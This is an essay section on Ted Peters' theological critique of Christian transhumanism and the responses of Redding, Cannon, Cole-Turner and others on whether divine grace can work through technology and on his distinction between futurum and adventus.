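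## Can God's grace work through technology?

Peters holds that people can be healed by grace but not by technology. Religious transhumanists can agree that grace does the healing and still ask how God delivers it. A Christian who recovers from pneumonia may thank God and also credit the antibiotics. If God heals lungs through drugs, God might change people more deeply through later inventions. In that case, the claim that only grace can heal people would not be an objection to technology.

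When Peters asked Jim Ledford, Micah Redding and Lincoln Cannon about their beliefs, each described a version of the view that God's grace can work through technology. Ronald Cole-Turner has developed this view more fully as theology.

### Growing into God's likeness

Peters asked Ledford, the Christian transhumanist he met in Arizona, how he reconciled Christianity with transhumanism. Ledford appealed to Irenaeus, a second-century bishop of Lyon. As Peters retold it in his 2014 talk, Irenaeus taught that people are born in God's image but have a long way to grow before they reach God's likeness. Christians call this growth sanctification, and Ledford thought the future transhumanists describe resembles it.

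The Eastern churches call the goal of this growth theosis. They teach that God means to draw humans into God's own life and make them like God. Peters accepts this goal, and in his Patheos column on the name "Christian transhumanism" he quotes the theologian Robert Jenson, who called theosis "the only possible end of a creation". Peters therefore disagrees with Ledford about the means. In the same column, he says that neither eastern nor western theologians are likely to accept transhumanist technology as a means of sanctification or theosis. He cites the Orthodox theologian Brandon Gallaher, who contrasts theosis with the "Luciferian fantasies" of people who want to make themselves gods.

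Ledford also ranked love above intelligence, which makes his position harder to defend. If people come to resemble God by loving more, a longer life or a quicker mind does not in itself make them more like God. Ledford would have to show that enhancement can increase love. Peters does not report whether Ledford tried to show this, and he did not press him on it.

### Made in a creator's image

Redding, a software developer, founded and directs the Christian Transhumanist Association, which began among evangelical Protestants in 2014. In an interview for Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 4* (2023), Peters asked him how technology could contribute to the redemption of the world. Redding answered that Christians have always used technology, citing hospitals, the printing press and the farm products that go into Communion. He described technology as "an outgrowth of being made in the image of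 a Creator" and said it is part of God's story of redemption, like every other aspect of human beings.

Peters then brought up the theologian Philip Hefner, who calls humans created co-creators, meaning creatures whom God made to create in turn. Redding agreed with Hefner and added that the first chapter of Genesis gives people a responsibility as well as an ability. Humans are the only species on Earth that can deflect a killer asteroid, and Redding thinks this is the kind of thing Genesis says they are here to do.

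His conclusion about redemption could mean either that God will redeem technology along with everything else people do, or that God uses technology to redeem people. Hefner's idea supports only the first reading. It implies that God wants people to invent things, which doesn't show that inventions can save anyone.

The Communion example supports the stronger reading better than Redding's other examples do. Lutherans believe that God gives grace through bread and wine, which people make, so Peters, as a Lutheran, can hardly say that grace never comes through manufactured things. But Lutherans attribute this grace to God's promise rather than to the way the bread is made. They don't expect better bread to convey more grace, whereas transhumanists expect better technology to do more.

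The Christian Transhumanist Association's *Transformative Theology* adds the story of Noah, whom God tells to build an ark, "the largest piece of technology the ancient world could imagine". God saves lives through engineering in this story, but after the flood God remarks that the human heart is still inclined to evil, which is close to Peters' point about technology and sin.

Cannon goes further than Redding by making the use of technology a duty. In his Patheos interview, he said that religious people should see God's grace in the combined power of religion and science, along with a duty to make ethical use of "all the means that grace affords us". In a 2015 article quoted in another Patheos column, he writes that God has commanded people to help one another "attain Godhood" through science and technology. On this view, a believer who rejected such technology would be refusing help that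 God provides. The Mormon belief that God worked with existing matter makes this view easier to hold, because it makes divine making more like human making than it is in Lutheran belief.

Peters answered both men warmly. He told Redding's readers that an evangelical "ought to find transhumanism attractive" and that he shared the belief that humans are created co-creators, but he said no technical advance could free people from sin. After the interview with Cannon, he asked whether technology is a means of grace, and replied that it cannot "on its own" deliver people from ambiguity.

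Neither Redding nor Cannon had said that technology could save people by itself. Redding's association speaks of technology "coupled with following Christ", and Cannon was talking about means that grace provides. Peters often limits his claim to technology acting alone. In 2018 he asked whether human co-creation could "by itself" bring people to the destiny God intends, and in 2024 he wrote that superintelligence cannot "on its own" deliver salvation. These are fair objections to a secular transhumanist who expects technology to save people without God, but they do not apply to someone who thinks God might use technology to save people.

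### Cole-Turner on what causes the change

Cole-Turner, a self-described progressive Protestant, teaches theology and ethics at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary. He had long been sympathetic to the idea of changing human nature. His 2011 collection contains both Peters' "Progress and Provolution" and a chapter by Cole-Turner himself. According to *Humanity 2.0* (2025), a discussion paper from ISCAST, an Australian organization for Christianity and science, Cole-Turner rejected in that chapter any theology that treats human nature as "fixed and final". He also argued against separating God's redemptive work from the redemptive actions of God's creatures.

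In *Going beyond the Human* (*Dialog*, 2015), Cole-Turner claims that transhumanism is a Christian concept. He argues that transhumanists secularized the Christian promise of theosis by adding evolution and technological progress. He wants Christians to reclaim transhumanism, critically, as part of sanctification. So at least one western theologian had connected the two years before Peters predicted that theologians would not.

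In the Christian Transhumanist Association's *Quotes on Christianity & Transhumanism*, Cole-Turner also says that transhumanists deserve Christians' thanks for "picking up a word we were not using" and returning it as questions. Dante used a similar word, *trasumanar*, in the *Paradiso* for passing beyond the human.

One of Cole-Turner's arguments is that redemption requires human nature to be changeable. In the *Dialog* article, as quoted by Mind Matters (2022), he writes that "a humanity that cannot be changed cannot be redeemed". The Mind Matters critic objects that Cole-Turner wants people to become posthuman rather than to change from sin to perfection, but the quoted passage names only sin and grace as the forces that reshape people. The argument works against Christians who think human nature must never change, but Peters can accept it because he believes that grace transforms people.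 It does not show that gene editing or a brain implant is the right kind of change.

Cole-Turner (2015) is more critical in a second article, published under the same title in *Theology and Science*. He asks whether Christians can accept transhumanism and answers "No, at least not in its usual form." Transhumanists say technology causes the change, while Christians say the cause is grace, the undeserved goodness of God. Cole-Turner does think that God works through technology. He says people may contribute to what God is doing, "but it is always God's doing".

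Technology thus becomes God's instrument, whereas transhumanists had made it the agent. Peters can be right that only grace transforms people even if God uses technology to do it, just as someone who says "the surgeon healed me" does not deny that the surgeon used a scalpel. In his column on names, Peters also calls the original transhumanist outlook "inescapably Pelagian". Cole-Turner avoids this charge because he credits God even for what people contribute.

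Peters treats Cole-Turner as an ally. In the Patheos column where he contrasts *futurum*, the future people make, with *adventus*, the future God gives, he quotes Cole-Turner's *Theology and Science* article on losing one's life for Christ. Cole-Turner writes that Christians let go of their lives and receive a greater life "lived for others, and therefore a life that is eternal". This passage fits Peters' argument, but he leaves out that the article also describes God as working through technology, which fits it less well.

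Cole-Turner extended the argument in *Steps toward a theology of Christian transhumanism* (2022), his chapter in a book that Peters co-edited. According to Peters' summary in his 2024 article, Cole-Turner says that Christian hope is never limited to what creation produces on its own, whether by evolution or by human technology, but that God's transforming presence always reaches the world through creation. Cole-Turner therefore thinks that theologians who separate nature from grace too sharply have exaggerated the contrast between the future God offers and the new things that arise from creation, including technology. Peters adds no objection, though the wording and emphasis of the summary may be partly his own.

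That contrast resembles Peters' distinction between *futurum* and *adventus*. Cole-Turner knew the distinction, since he edited the 2011 chapter in which Peters drew it. But the abstracts of Cole-Turner's 2015 articles do not mention Peters, and Peters does not present the 2022 chapter as a reply to Cole-Turner. The criticism is relevant to Peters' argument whether or not Cole-Turner had Peters in mind.

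Even if grace always comes through creation, as Cole-Turner holds, Christians still need to know which inventions God is working through, since creation includes both ventilators and nerve gas. According to the ISCAST paper, he would judge attempts to transform people by whether they do good. In the podcast *Ron Cole-Turner & The Theology of Transformation* (Redding and Cole-Turner, 2017), he explains that he does not think the usual line between therapy and enhancement can settle the matter. He therefore has to judge each technology by its effects, much as Peters tells researchers to do.

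### Do futurum and adventus survive?

Cole-Turner's argument defeats a crude version of Peters' distinction, in which engineers produce some things and God produces others, with no overlap. Peters sometimes encourages that version, as when he ends the Patheos column by telling readers to trust "God's adventus rather than the heroic futurum of H+". But earlier in the column he attributes human creativity to *adventus*, and in the 2014 talk he refuses to treat God's gift and human engineering as "either or".

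In the talk, Peters still said that God supplies the vision and people do the work. In the column, he says God also frees people to do that work. By that point he and Cole-Turner agree on almost everything except the end of history, where Peters leaves the last step to God alone.

Cole-Turner's claim that grace *always* comes through creation implies that the final transformation will too, but not that it will come through technology, because creation includes far more than technology. Peters looks to the risen Christ as the model of what humans will become, and Christians believe that God raised Christ's human body, which is part of creation, without technology. Peters could therefore accept Cole-Turner's claim and still deny technology a part in the resurrection of the dead. To refute Peters, Cole-Turner would need to argue that God will use human inventions to raise the dead too, and Peters'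 summary includes no such argument from him.

The distinction still holds in this modest form, but it no longer counts against religious transhumanists. Peters used it in 2008 against people who expected nothing beyond *futurum*, whereas Cole-Turner, Redding and Cannon all expect God to act.

### Transhumanist Christianity

In his 2024 article, Peters proposed changing the name. He thinks the noun in a phrase "bears the weight", so that "Christian transhumanism" puts a secular movement first. He prefers "Transhumanist Christianity", in which Christian aims decide what to accept from transhumanism. He compares the theologian to a supermarket shopper who feels the avocados before deciding which to buy. Transhumanist Christians might even form something like a denomination, provided they kept to three conditions:

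1. They thank God for making humans creative.
2. They treat technology only as a means and take their ends from religion.
3. They remain realistic about sin and rely on grace for salvation.

Peters expects gratitude to restrain pride, since people who thank God for their talents are less likely to worship what they make. To support the second condition, he cites Nick Bostrom's proposal to give an AI the goal of following other AIs that might exist elsewhere. Peters points out that people would have to supply this goal and concludes that choosing a highest good is a religious act. But atheists choose highest goods too, and if that makes them religious, being religious no longer distinguishes Christians from secular transhumanists.

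Andrew Sloane and Ian Packer raise a further difficulty in the ISCAST paper, although they are not answering Peters. They argue that technologies change what people value and so are not neutral tools. Dyslexia, for example, became a disability only in societies that expect everyone to read. Christians who adopt a technology to serve their goals may find that it has changed those goals.

Redding and Cole-Turner could accept all three conditions. Cannon relies on grace too, but his sympathy for a Pelagian view of sin would make the third harder for him to accept. Since the conditions exclude very little of what Redding and Cole-Turner want, it is odd that Peters also says Christian transhumanism "currently does not exist" and could not. He argues that some defining elements of transhumanism "might turn out to be irreconcilable" with Christian teaching, but a possible conflict does not prove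 that Christian transhumanism is impossible. He also begins the article by saying that Christian transhumanism "has arrived on the scene", and he sits on the academic advisory council of Redding's association. He probably means that nobody has yet combined Christianity and transhumanism into a coherent doctrine.

In a March 2022 article for *First Things*, which Peters quotes, Wesley J. Smith says that a person can no more be a Christian transhumanist than a Christian Muslim. He calls transhumanism materialistic and utopian and says it treats immortality as a human achievement, whereas Christians believe in God, see the world as fallen and receive eternal life as a mercy.

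Smith describes many secular transhumanists accurately, but not Cole-Turner, who rejects the usual form of transhumanism for much the same reason. Smith's conclusion follows only if transhumanism includes materialism by definition. Under Blackford's definition, a transhumanist need only favour using technology to enhance people. Peters agrees with Smith about the secular worldview, writing in his Patheos column that there is "no way to Christianize" it. But he also writes there that the term "Christian transhumanism" is not a mistake, and he would use the technologies for Christian purposes, which puts him closer to Cole-Turner in practice.

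This is not much of a concession, because Peters had held most of it for a long time. In *Techno-Secularism, Religion, and the Created Co-Creator* (2005), published three years before his first article against transhumanism, he urged believers to "press technology into the service" of transforming the world and themselves, with God's promised new creation as the guide. He has never conceded that technology could help to remove sin or bring about the final transformation.

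Peters also helped to publish most of this debate. Redding, Cannon, Cole-Turner and Gallaher wrote chapters for *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics*, the 2022 book he co-edited. *Theology and Science*, which he co-edits, published articles by Cole-Turner and Cannon in the same 2015 issue, with Cole-Turner's directly after one by Peters. The interviews with Redding and Cannon appeared in his column, where he wrote the conclusions and they had no chance to reply further. He gave other views plenty of space, but nobody in those interviews pressed him on what he meant by "on its own".

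The ISCAST paper appeared elsewhere, although it thanks Peters for his advice. Jonathan Gunnell, the vice president of Redding's association, wrote its chapter on Christian transhumanism, which discusses Peters' argument by name and does not dispute it. Gunnell calls the hope of eliminating sin by genetic engineering "at best wishful thinking", and he accepts both *futurum* and *adventus*. He writes that people will transform themselves by *futurum* until Christ returns, and that the means will be *adventus* after that. This separates the two more sharply than Peters does, since Peters thinks *adventus* is already at work.

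Gunnell thinks *futurum* could conceivably bring about the world of Isaiah 65, where anyone who dies at a hundred seems a mere child, in the coming decades or in a century or two. Because people in that world still die, he distinguishes it from the new heaven and new earth of Revelation. But three verses before the passage he quotes, God promises to create "new heavens and a new earth", so Isaiah presents even those long lives as something God will bring about.
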